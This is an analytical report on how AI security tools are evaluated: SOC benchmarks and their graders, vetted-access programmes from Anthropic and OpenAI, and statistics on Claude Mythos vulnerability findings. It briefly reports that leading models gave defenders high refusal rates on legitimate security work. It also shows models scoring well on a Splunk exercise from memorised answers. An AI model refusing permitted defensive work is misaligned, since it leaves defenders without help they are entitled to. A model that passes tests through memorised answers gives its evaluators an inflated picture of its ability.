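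SOC-bench is still a conceptual design. Cai, DeStefano and colleagues (2026), in *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities*, base it on the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. The agents would have to spot the attack early, examine the damaged files, work out what data the attackers stole, identify the attackers and recommend how to contain them. The team, from Pennsylvania State University, sets five principles:

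- Use an attack that really happened and the kinds of data that defenders really have.
- Give no hints about how the tasks depend on each other.
- Grade outcomes and ignore how the agents reached them.
- Include the flaws of real systems, such as late, false and missing alerts.
- Don't tie the test to current AI techniques.

The second principle addresses how errors build up across tasks, which the other benchmarks mostly leave out. In a real incident, a mistake about which machines the attacker reached will lead to bad advice about which ones to disconnect. If an agent did each of five tasks correctly 90% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would complete all five without a mistake only 59% of the time. Testing each task separately can't show the effect of one error causing another.

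| Benchmark | Built by | Task | Grading | Best published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIR-Bench | AWS | Judge alerts and find evidence | Answer key, text matching and an AI model | 97.1% of attacks detected, 73.4% of false alarms rejected (Amazon's agent) |
| ExCyTIn-Bench | Microsoft, Pennsylvania State University and others | Answer questions by searching logs | Partial credit, with an AI model as grader | 0.606 (Claude Opus 4.5) |
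| CyberSOCEval | Meta and CrowdStrike | Multiple-choice questions | All or nothing | 34% on malware, 53% on reports |
| Open Security Benchmark | Sola Security | Questions about accounts and permissions | Two AI models and fixed checks | None |
| SOC-bench | Pennsylvania State University | Respond to a ransomware attack | Outcomes only | None |

### Who or what does the grading

A written investigation is much harder to grade than a yes-or-no answer. Having experts do the grading is slow and expensive, so several of these benchmarks use an AI model instead.

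In SIR-Bench, the AI grader starts by assuming that no attack happened and accepts an attack verdict only if the agent's evidence supports it. This is a good precaution, because the grader might otherwise give credit to a confident report that only repeats the alert. It probably does less to catch dismissals made without proper investigation, since a dismissal matches the grader's starting assumption.

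AWS also tried using an AI model to match the agent's findings to the answer key, but human reviewers often disagreed with it. The team switched to ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order, and counts a score above 0.42 as a match. This method agreed with human reviewers 91.3% of the time, but it can match statements with opposite meanings. For example, "The attacker copied files from the payroll bucket" and "The attacker copied no files from the payroll bucket" get a score of 0.94.

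Engelberg and colleagues use two AI graders from different providers, because a model may favour answers that resemble its own. Each grader scores several attempts at every question, and the final mark is the most common one, or the lower one if there is a tie. The researchers also report how often the graders agree, which readers need to know to judge how far to trust a score.

Evaluators also disagree about whether to grade the agent's method. Cai and colleagues argue against it because an AI system may find a better method than a human would. Elastic, a security vendor that tests AI models inside its own agent, gives a plausible answer at most 6 out of 10 if the agent didn't run the searches or lookups the task required. An agent that declares a file malicious without checking it may be right about that file and wrong about the next one.

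Elastic's worry is justified, but a fixed list of required steps could penalise an agent that used a faster method. SOC-bench sensibly requires agents to cite specific log entries for their conclusions, so a grader can check the evidence regardless of how the agent found it.

### Newer models and remembered answers

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 date from late 2025, and CyberSOCEval's published scores are for older models. The published results for ExCyTIn-Bench and CyberSOCEval do not seem to include the models that companies use in late 2026.

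The most recent comparison, *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, July 2026), tested newer models on a training exercise that the software company Splunk released in 2017. The exercise has 31 scored questions about a defaced website and a ransomware attack at a fictional company. The researchers also gave the models the questions without any logs or tools, a check that more benchmarks should copy.

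| Model | With logs and tools | Question only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 50.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.7% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 54.9% |

Some models got half the points without looking at any evidence, so they had probably seen the answers in their training data. Claude Opus 4.8 has the top score, but the results for GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Fable 5 are better evidence of skill. The exercise is also easier than real work because agents receive hints after wrong answers, though the hints lower their scores, and they get earlier answers as background for 23 of the questions.

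Small differences in the table mean little, because two runs of the same named model differed by almost as much as the top and bottom scores in the table. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.4% in one run and 78.8% in a later one, after OpenAI had verified the testers' account. Kassianik and colleagues don't claim that the verification caused the drop, because other things may have changed too.

Memorisation will be a problem for other benchmarks too. Wu and colleagues consider leaked answers unlikely because their benchmark was new when they ran their tests, but the data is now public and later models may have trained on it. SOC-bench has the same problem because it uses a real attack, and a model's training data may include a great deal about Colonial Pipeline. Sola Security can regenerate its invented companies with new data, so answers memorised from an old version wouldn't help with a new one.

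### Why the authors' interests matter

Many of these benchmarks come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. AWS tested its own agent on cases it had written, using its own logs. CrowdStrike, which developed CyberSOCEval with Meta, sells an agent that handles security alerts. Meta's Llama models generated most of the CyberSOCEval questions, which could make them easier for Llama models to answer, as Deason and colleagues acknowledge.

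SecurityBrief reports that the vendor Simbian published a benchmark and said that leading models struggle at defence unless they have sophisticated software around them. Simbian sells such software and claims 95% accuracy with it in production. Its claim that models need such software is plausible, because Tsegai and colleagues also found that the software around the model made a very large difference. The 95% figure, like CrowdStrike's 98%, is much weaker evidence, because a single accuracy figure doesn't show how many attacks the agent missed.

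The companies can reasonably reply that they hold the realistic data. AWS has records of real attacks on its customers that universities can't get, and a retailer that has been hacked is unlikely to publish its logs. Without benchmarks from companies such as AWS and Microsoft, researchers would have to rely more on invented incidents and old training exercises.

The benchmarks' methods are also public, so outsiders can find errors. Microsoft staff found a bug in CyberSOCEval's code for the malware questions, and the results were corrected in October 2025. Readers can see that SIR-Bench's tables are inconsistent only because AWS published them. CrowdStrike supports its "over 98%" figure with just a footnote and provides nothing that an outsider could check.

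This reply works well for ExCyTIn-Bench and CyberSOCEval, which anyone can download and run. It is weaker for SIR-Bench, because in April 2026 AWS was still planning to release the cases. Outsiders can see that something is wrong with SIR-Bench's tables but can't rerun the test to find out what. Even an open benchmark gives an agent an advantage if it uses the kind of logs the agent's maker knows best. Amazon's agent, for example, might do considerably worse at a company that uses another cloud provider.

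### No comparison of products

None of these benchmarks compares commercial security agents on equal terms. SIR-Bench has results for only one agent. ExCyTIn-Bench and CyberSOCEval compare language models rather than finished agents, and Microsoft (2025) presents ExCyTIn-Bench as a way for business leaders to assess those models. Such comparisons are more useful to a company that builds its own agent than to the retailer, which is buying a finished one.

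Elastic ran 21 requests through more than two dozen models, using the same agent, tools and data each time, and hid the models' names from the graders. It found that the ranking changed from task to task, so a model that was excellent at searching for threats could be mediocre at carrying out a response in the right order. This is a careful way to choose a model for Elastic's product, but it doesn't show whether Elastic's agent is better than a competitor's. It also provides little evidence about false alarms, because all the requests concern one real intrusion.

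Open Security Benchmark comes closest to what the retailer needs, because anyone can connect their own agent and test it on private data. But so far it covers accounts and permissions, not incidents.

Comparing products fairly would take a lot of work. ExCyTIn-Bench keeps its logs in an ordinary database, while commercial agents are designed to connect to a customer's monitoring software. Someone would have to build that connection for each product, and a poor score might then be the fault of the connection rather than the agent. Vendors could also tune their products to any public cases. A buyer can ask each vendor which model its agent uses and look up that model's scores, but vendors may not say, and the model is only part of the product.

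## How AI developers and security vendors work together

With some of the newest tools, the retailer couldn't try the model separately from the tool, even if the vendor said which model it used. Anthropic and OpenAI offer their strongest security models only to applicants they have vetted, including many of the vendors that want the retailer's business. An AI developer can therefore decide both which vendors get the best model and who can check how good it is.

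### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, in which partners would use an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 launch partners, including the security vendors CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, as well as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) the model read and $125 per million it wrote.

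Organisations spent the next two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). In June Anthropic added about 150 of them, bringing the total to roughly 200. The new members came from more than 15 countries and had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access.

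Choosing members by how much damage an attack on them could do is a sensible way to share scarce access, but it doesn't bring in people whose job is to measure products, and none of the launch partners is a testing lab.

In October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three tiers and said that Glasswing's members would move to the highest, Specialized Access. Anthropic's guide, *Cyber Verification Program*, says that Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants for that tier. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the newest model in the family is available only to vetted organisations.

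The government can also cut off access. In 2026 it used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend all access to Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic later restored access for some US organisations. A rule that favours American users would complicate product testing, because SE Labs, AV-Comparatives and AVLab are all European.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI began vetting defenders in February 2026 with a pilot described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), and has since renamed the programme Daybreak. In April its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) set out the principle that defenders should get broad access, and that those who earn more trust should get more. By September the programme covered 2,000 approved organisations, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders*. That is about ten times as many as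 Glasswing had in June. OpenAI has also promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months (*Daybreak*).

The two companies now divide their users in similar ways.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations, normally up to 75 users each |
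| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, normally up to 25 users each |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Defensive work, mostly with general-purpose models | Organisations and individuals |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Exploit testing and research with specialised security models | Organisations |

*OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) describes OpenAI's newest specialised model, which looks for vulnerabilities and helps patch them. Daybreak Red members need additional approval to use it.

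Most customers will use these models through another company's products. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names 16 partners that can build the models into products or services, and says that access to the model stays with the partner. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco are on both this list and Glasswing's. OpenAI's list also includes the accounting firms EY, KPMG and PwC. Accounting firms write SOC 2 reports, and independence rules limit what they can sell to companies they audit, but a buyer should still ask whether its vendor's auditor has a business relationship with the vendor's model supplier.

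OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* describes how CrowdStrike uses OpenAI's models to assess risks in customers' cloud accounts and how Proofpoint uses them in an agent that investigates alerts. OpenAI invites partners to "build and validate" products like these with its engineers' support. That work is useful, but it isn't independent validation, because the product's seller and the model's supplier do the checking.

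On October 21, OpenAI published a policy blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. It describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders can benefit from AI before strong attack tools become widely available. OpenAI wants governments to require AI developers, companies that host models, and users to secure the systems they control. It also wants stronger public institutions to test models before release and support independent assessments. Those assessments concern the developers of the most capable models, so the retailer would still need separate evidence about an alert agent built on such a model.

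### The Open Secure AI Alliance

The chipmaker NVIDIA is taking a different approach. It leads the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition announced on July 27, 2026, that aims to build open-source security tools for AI agents. *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that nearly 40 companies joined, including Microsoft, Cisco and CrowdStrike. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI weren't on the initial list, and the reasons aren't clear. They might have stayed out because they sell access to closed models, although Microsoft does too, and the alliance says that defenders need both open and closed models.

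All three did sign OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter from August with more than 120 signatories. NVIDIA, AMTSO, MITRE and the testing labs mentioned so far are not on the list. Signing the letter commits an organization to little, but the list gives a fair idea of who takes part in these discussions.

At the Black Hat security conference in August, the Open Secure AI Alliance introduced its SAFE guidelines and open tools for securing agents. *Open Secure AI Alliance Expands at Black Hat* (Kerravala, 2026) presents the guidelines as a framework for companies that want to deploy AI more safely. Like the certificates vendors show buyers, such a framework doesn't include a detection rate for any product.

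Open tools have an advantage for testers because a lab can download them, run them on its own computers and read the code, and nobody can close the lab's account halfway through a test. The same applies to open-weight models, which anyone can download. But attackers can download them too, and Gene Moody of the security company Action1, quoted by Muncaster, points out that someone running a model locally can remove its safety controls.

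John Strand, who owns a security testing company, told Muncaster that many such initiatives are trying to set industry standards before governments do. This motive is plausible and not necessarily bad, since the companies know the technology, but they would be setting standards for their own products.

### How partnerships shape norms

Anthropic says openly that it wants this kind of influence. It hopes that Glasswing will "spur institutions toward operating norms" suited to cheap and powerful hacking models. At the launch, Anthropic planned to make recommendations on matters such as vulnerability disclosure and standards for regulated industries, and suggested that an independent body might eventually take over the work.

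Access rules can already influence who counts as a qualified tester. In June Anthropic said it would give priority to "safety testers", among others, in later expansions. Under the October rules, a security firm applying for Red Team Access can qualify with, for example, recent credit for discovering a vulnerability or an accreditation for penetration testing. These are good signs that a firm can break into systems. A product-testing lab also has to treat competing products fairly and count false positives, and Anthropic doesn't ask applicants about either. If other companies copy these criteria, skill at attacking could become the accepted qualification for testing.

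Vendors are also starting to cite their admission to AI developers' verification programs as evidence of how they operate. In *Secure.com Joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program*, Secure.com calls its acceptance "an independent read on how we operate, not a marketing badge". Anthropic checks applicants, but it also supplies Secure.com's model, and the check doesn't cover whether Secure.com's product catches attacks.

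Partnerships also affect which numbers people compare. Anthropic's main figure for Glasswing's first weeks was more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. OpenAI counts 1,885 issues in 65 open-source projects, 661 patches, and 458 patches that the projects' maintainers accepted. The number of accepted patches is the best measure because somebody outside OpenAI judged each patch worth having. OpenAI describes the 1,885 issues as findings "surfaced for validation", so some may be wrong. None of these counts includes the flaws that the models missed.

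If such counts become the usual measure, buyers will have trouble comparing products. For example, one vendor might scan ten million lines of code and find 500 flaws, while another scans one million lines and finds 100. The first vendor found more flaws in total, but the second found twice as many per line. That higher rate could mean that the second vendor has a better tool, or only that its customers write worse code.

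Anthropic follows the software industry's convention for disclosing flaws, according to its May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). It publishes details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. AI has put pressure on this convention. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up, so the pace now depends partly on negotiation between Anthropic and the maintainers.

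The delay protects users, but it also prevents outsiders from examining much of the evidence while it is current. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and was offering its successor by June 9, according to Axios. A flaw reported on launch day could still have been secret 63 days later, when the model that found it already had a successor. Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of many unreleased findings, so it can't quietly change them, but outsiders can't check whether the flaws are real or serious until it releases the details.

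Anthropic reports that Cisco, a Glasswing partner, released its Foundry Security Spec so that others could build an evaluation system similar to its own. Publishing the method is more helpful than keeping it private, because critics can look for mistakes. But Cisco also sells security products and is trying out OpenAI's models in scanners for agents' tools. If many companies adopt its specification, they will also adopt its view of which problems deserve attention. A testing lab could reasonably borrow from the specification, as long as it adds cases Cisco didn't think of.

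AI developers also have influence through the benchmarks they support. Anthropic supported the development of ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two academic benchmarks of how well models write exploits, and then reported that Mythos Preview was the strongest performer on both. It didn't specify in the update whether it gave money, access to models or something else. The result may well be right, and academic benchmarks are better evidence than a test that the winner wrote itself, such as Lakera's PINT. Developers' support probably affects which benchmarks get built more than it affects the results. An AI developer has a reason to help measure how well its model attacks software, because it needs to know how dangerous the model is. Nobody has the same reason to pay for a comparison of how many real intrusions commercial alert agents dismiss by mistake.

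### Supplier, competitor and source of evidence

In March 2026, a report that Anthropic was testing Mythos pushed down cybersecurity firms' share prices, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026). Investors apparently saw Anthropic as a competitor. A few weeks later, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks became its partners.

Some AI developers compete with the security vendors they supply. Anthropic sells Claude Security, which scans a company's code for vulnerabilities, rates their severity and suggests fixes for a human to approve. It also supplies models to vendors whose products do similar work. OpenAI is in the same position with Codex Security.

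Suppose the retailer is choosing between Claude Security and a vendor's scanner that runs on an Anthropic model. Anthropic gets paid either way, but it doesn't have to treat the two equally. On August 21 it added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, while its partners' products would get the model "soon", according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The delay may be because partners need time to build and check their integrations. But a test that autumn could have ranked Claude Security first only because it had the newer model.

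Anthropic has an advantage on price as well. At the prices it set for Mythos Preview, a scan that read 20 million tokens and wrote two million would cost $750. Anthropic charges Claude Security customers only for tokens. A vendor that pays the same price for tokens has to charge more than $750 or lose money, unless it can do the scan with fewer tokens.

Anthropic also publishes much of the evidence about both kinds of product. Its May update reports what partners found with Mythos Preview and that customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with Claude Security in three weeks. Anthropic acknowledges that patching was faster than in its open-source work largely because companies were fixing their own code. But it chose which partners' results to include, and the partners have little reason to complain in public about a supplier whose next model they will want.

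Vendors have some leverage over AI developers. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco work with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so they can threaten to switch. A vendor that can swap models also has a good reason to compare them carefully. Its findings would be useful to buyers, though it may prefer not to share them.

The consulting firm Accenture is one of OpenAI's partners, and in September it also agreed to evaluate Anthropic's models independently. Anthropic's *Partnerships* page says that both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Accenture could do this honestly and well, but readers of its evaluations should know that it also sells services built on a competitor's models.

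### What the access terms mean for testers

A testing lab can check whether an alert agent misses intrusions by testing the finished product, as long as the vendor's licence allows this. The lab also needs access to the model if it wants to separate the model's contribution from that of the rest of the product, or to use the model to attack a firewall.

eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* mentions developing and evaluating security tools as legitimate reasons to want fuller access, and reports that Anthropic directs eligible professionals to the Cyber Verification Program. But Anthropic's guide has no category for testing labs, and its rules fit their work badly. Approval normally covers only "internal use", meaning security work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. Work for customers needs a separate approval.

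As written, Anthropic's rules accommodate a commissioned test more easily than an independent one. A vendor that hires a lab to test its product is the lab's customer, so the lab could apply to do the work as a managed service. If the lab tests ten products on its own initiative, it has no customer, and the products aren't its own. It could argue that it is working on its own infrastructure because it installs the products on its own network, and Anthropic might well agree.

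OpenAI's addendum for Trusted Access members, in use in August 2026, allows "legitimate, defensive, and authorized" security work by the member's own staff. If an AI firewall runs in its vendor's cloud, a lab that attacks the firewall itself may be attacking a live system, and would need the vendor's permission for the work to be "authorized". The vendor could then block the test by refusing permission, without relying on its own licence.

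The two companies also keep considerable power over members:

- Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.
- OpenAI can suspend access without a refund to protect its services "or its business".
- If a member breaks OpenAI's access terms and a third party makes OpenAI pay damages, the member must cover them, without the usual limit on liability.

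Nothing suggests that either company has used these powers to punish a critic. But a small lab would have to consider the possibility before publishing a bad result, especially under OpenAI's wording, because a bad result could hurt OpenAI's business.

A lab can also lose access through no fault of its own. OpenAI removed some individuals' access to Daybreak Blue after an error in its verification process and told them to apply again. If this happened to a lab after it had tested six of ten products, the lab might have to test the other four against a newer model.

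Neither Anthropic's guide nor OpenAI's addendum has a rule on publishing test results, but members also have to accept Anthropic's programme terms or OpenAI's general services agreement, which may restrict publication. Tamnoon, a security vendor in Anthropic's programme, says that access comes with confidentiality requirements. A lab should therefore get written permission to publish before it starts, while it can still decline to take part.

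Data retention makes it hard to keep test cases secret. Anthropic normally requires members to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means the AI developer, like the vendor of a cloud firewall, could keep a lab's secret attacks. Some organisations have exemptions, and Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. A testing lab would have a strong case for either arrangement.

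Even an approved tester may not know which safeguards are active in the model it is testing. A Daybreak Red member that sends requests to OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra has to switch on the Daybreak setting, or the model keeps its standard safeguards. OpenAI warns that an ordinary response doesn't confirm that the setting is on. Two labs could therefore both correctly report that they tested GPT-6.1 Terra, even if the model's refusal rates were very different in their tests.

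### Whether the restrictions should apply to testers

Anthropic and OpenAI have good reasons to restrict their strongest models. Anthropic's Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. The maintainers fixed the flaw before Anthropic described it. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone, attackers might have found flaws like this first. In May Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such models. Axios notes that selective access also lets AI developers make money from models they consider too dangerous to release, but this doesn't make the safety argument wrong.

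The policy also hinders defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them were getting high refusal rates from the leading models. According to Muncaster, when two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself because safety filters made American closed models less useful. The policy may also hinder attackers less than hoped. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, says in Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) that malicious groups don't need the most advanced models to do real harm.

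On balance, restricting ordinary users' access to the strongest models seems right. Keeping out testing labs is much harder to justify, because there are so few of them. Adding ten labs to Glasswing's 200 or so organisations would have increased the number with access by about 5%. Adding ten to OpenAI's 2,000 would increase it by 0.5%. A lab might be easier to break into than a bank, but Anthropic can require the same security measures from both, and testing labs already handle live malware.

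The safety argument against lab testing is weakest for finished products, which buyers most need tested. Anthropic argues that the risk is much lower when users receive only a specific output, such as a patch or an alert, and can't direct the model. If that makes a product safe enough to sell to thousands of companies, a lab can safely test it too.

A good test of such a product includes attempts to misuse it, but Anthropic prohibits requests with stated malicious intent in every tier of its programme. A lab that poses as a criminal to find out whether the product will help one could look just like a real criminal. The lab therefore needs to tell the AI developer in advance which accounts it will use and roughly when. The developer doesn't need to see the test cases or approve the results.

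The case for secrecy should also weaken with time. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Once attackers can get a similar model elsewhere, withholding Mythos Preview from a testing lab protects very little.

Restrictions on publishing should likewise distinguish attack methods from overall test results. A lab that discovers a way around a widely used firewall should give the vendor time to fix the flaw before describing the method, and the 90-day convention would work well enough for that. But reporting that the firewall missed 30% of attacks, with a false positive rate of 2%, would barely help an attacker. The lab can publish those figures immediately and add the details once the vendor has fixed the problem.

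## Evidence on AI tools that find software vulnerabilities

The retailer could also buy a tool that looks for flaws in its website's code. Much of the public evidence on the strongest of these tools comes from Anthropic, which used Claude Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and has published running totals of the findings. The totals are large, and people have drawn very different conclusions from them.

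### From 23,019 suspected flaws to 3,900 serious ones

By May 22, 2026, the model had reported 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical, the two most serious grades. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. Six outside security firms did nearly all of the reviews, and Anthropic did the rest. The reviewers judged 1,587 findings (90.6%) to be real, and 1,094 (62.4%) to be both real and high or critical.

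Anthropic then estimated that the model was on track to have found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source code. The calculation is short:

6,202 × (1,094 / 1,752) ≈ 3,873

This estimate applies the reviewers' results to 4,450 findings they hadn't assessed. If those findings are serious half as often as the reviewed ones, the total is about 2,500.

The reviewed cases probably differ from the rest, because Anthropic didn't pick them at random. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) describe the process in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. After a scan, another copy of the model checks whether each reported bug is "real and interesting". Anthropic then sends the most severe findings to its paid reviewers.

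The estimate of 3,900 serious flaws would be too high if the reviewers saw the critical findings before the high ones. A critical finding lowered by one grade still counts as serious, but a high finding lowered by one grade no longer does, so the share of serious flaws would fall as the reviewers worked down the list. The estimate could also be too low, because reviewers might raise some of the 16,817 findings that the model rated medium or low.

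In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that reviewers had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. By May, reviewers had lowered the ratings of 493 of the 1,587 real flaws (31%) to medium or below, so the first 198 reports evidently weren't typical of what followed.

The software's maintainers seem to be stricter still. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared the model's and the maintainers' ratings of the same findings. The model rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The maintainers therefore confirmed at most 56% of the model's high and critical ratings. At that rate, if 90.6% of the 6,202 findings are real, at most about 3,150 would be serious flaws. Maintainers know best how people use their code, though they may be reluctant to call their own mistakes critical.

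### The newest figures

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of its findings and last updated it on November 2. Some of the May counts are still available in a message archived by Openwall (2026) and in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*.

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
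| Judged real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

Both columns cover flaws of every severity, and the November column includes findings from other Claude models, so the 94.2% is not an update of the 90.6% for serious findings. In May, findings that the model rated high or critical made up 27% of all suspected flaws but about 92% of the reviewed ones, so even the overall rate of 90.8% was very weak evidence about the less severe ones.

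Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines "true positives" in these figures to include duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the affected code. The true-positive rate therefore measures how often the model describes a real defect, not how often that defect is new or worth fixing.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), also by Garrity, questions how the rate could rise while duplicates grew from two to more than 1,600. The definition probably explains most of this, since a duplicate of a real bug still counts as real. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a reason to attract attention, but its question revealed a weakness in the measure.

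VulnCheck's most quoted figure, that only 217 of the 37,966 findings have been marked fixed, is less fair. Poireault (2026) repeated it in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that 217 entries have the status "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a patch. The trends differ even more, since the ledger gained 15 fixes between VulnCheck's September and November reports while the dashboard's count of patched flaws rose by 208.

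Anthropic should explain the gap. The larger number is probably closer to what maintainers have fixed, though outsiders can't easily check all of it. Some maintainers release a patch without publishing an advisory, and in May Anthropic said it was using Claude to look for those patches.

Dividing the number of patched flaws by 37,966 is also misleading because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. They have patched about 12% of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic reported, up from 6% in May. That share is still low, though many maintainers are volunteers.

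### Reports that nobody reviewed

About 63% of the reports that maintainers received had no outside review. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) attributes this to a shortage of people to validate the findings. It announces OSS Scanner, a service that sends unreviewed reports to projects that ask for them.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, said in November that he had received 45 vulnerability reports from Anthropic. VulnCheck gives the results for 34 of them: 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were low-severity vulnerabilities, and nine were still waiting for a verdict. Of the 25 assessed reports, six, or 24%, identified real vulnerabilities.

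The 94.2% covers only findings that outside firms reviewed, so this doesn't contradict it. Curl is also only one of 680 projects, and many people had already searched its code for flaws. But the retailer would be in much the same position as Stenberg. If it buys a scanner without a human review service, its own engineers will have to find out which reports are real, and they can't tell from Anthropic's rate for reviewed findings how many hours that will take.

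### The "editing" objection

Anthropic picks the findings to be reviewed, hires the reviewers and publishes the totals. In The New Stack, a technology news site, Justin Beals called this "editing". If a company sends its most promising findings for review, it can honestly report how many were real, but that rate may still be too high for the findings it didn't send. Anthropic also controls who can use the model, so outsiders can't simply repeat the scan.

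The review firms have a reason to be careful, because they write the reports that go to maintainers and a series of bogus reports would damage their reputations. A firm that wants more work from Anthropic might still be generous in doubtful cases. The dashboard gives one combined rate for all six firms, so readers can't see whether some are more generous than others.

The best reply to Beals is that anyone can check a flaw once maintainers have confirmed and patched it. The maintainers don't work for Anthropic, and changes to open-source programs are public. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a widely used encryption library, that would have let an attacker forge certificates and run a convincing copy of a bank's website. The maintainers have fixed it, and anyone can read the public record and the new code. Anthropic calls patches a slower but more reliable measure than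 its true positive rate.

The hashes of unreleased findings strengthen this reply, because each one covers the description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings. Anthropic has also promised never to remove a hash from the ledger, even if it withdraws the finding. But the ledger had only 7,349 entries in November. The other 30,600 or so suspected flaws have no public hash, and Anthropic could drop any of them without outsiders noticing.

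A patch is better evidence that a flaw exists than that it is severe, because careful maintainers fix harmless bugs too. VulnCheck tries to measure severity by whether attackers exploit a flaw, and found that they had exploited only two of 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. That may mean that most of the flaws weren't very useful to attackers. But the number would also be low if the programme had achieved its purpose of fixing flaws before attackers could use them.

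Anthropic could answer most of the objection with fairly little extra work. Outside firms haven't reviewed 31,590 of its suspected flaws. If they reviewed a random 400 of these, they could estimate what share of the 31,590 are real to within about five percentage points, while adding only 6% to the reviews they have already done.

### Flaws that the model missed

Reviewers can check only the flaws a model reports, so its true positive rate doesn't measure how many it missed. For example, Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic sent Mozilla, which makes Firefox, 112 bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in the browser, and that all of them were real. Mythos Preview, a newer model, then found 271 more security bugs for Mozilla to fix in a single release. Some flaws that Mozilla fixed around that time had been in the code for 15 or 20 years.

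To measure directly how many vulnerabilities a tool misses, a tester needs code with known flaws. CyberGym, an academic benchmark, nearly meets this requirement. Anthropic reports that AI models now find more than 85% of the vulnerabilities in the benchmark, up from under 20% at the start of 2025. But Carlini and colleagues warn that memorised answers can inflate such rates.

A rough estimate is possible even without known flaws. If one tool finds *a* flaws, a second tool finds *b*, and *c* flaws are on both lists, the total number is about

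*ab* / *c*

If the tools find 100 and 80 flaws and have 40 in common, the estimated total is 200. Together they have found 140, so about 60 remain. The formula assumes that the tools search independently. Two AI models will probably find the same easy flaws and miss the same difficult ones, which makes the estimate too low. The retailer could still use it as a minimum.

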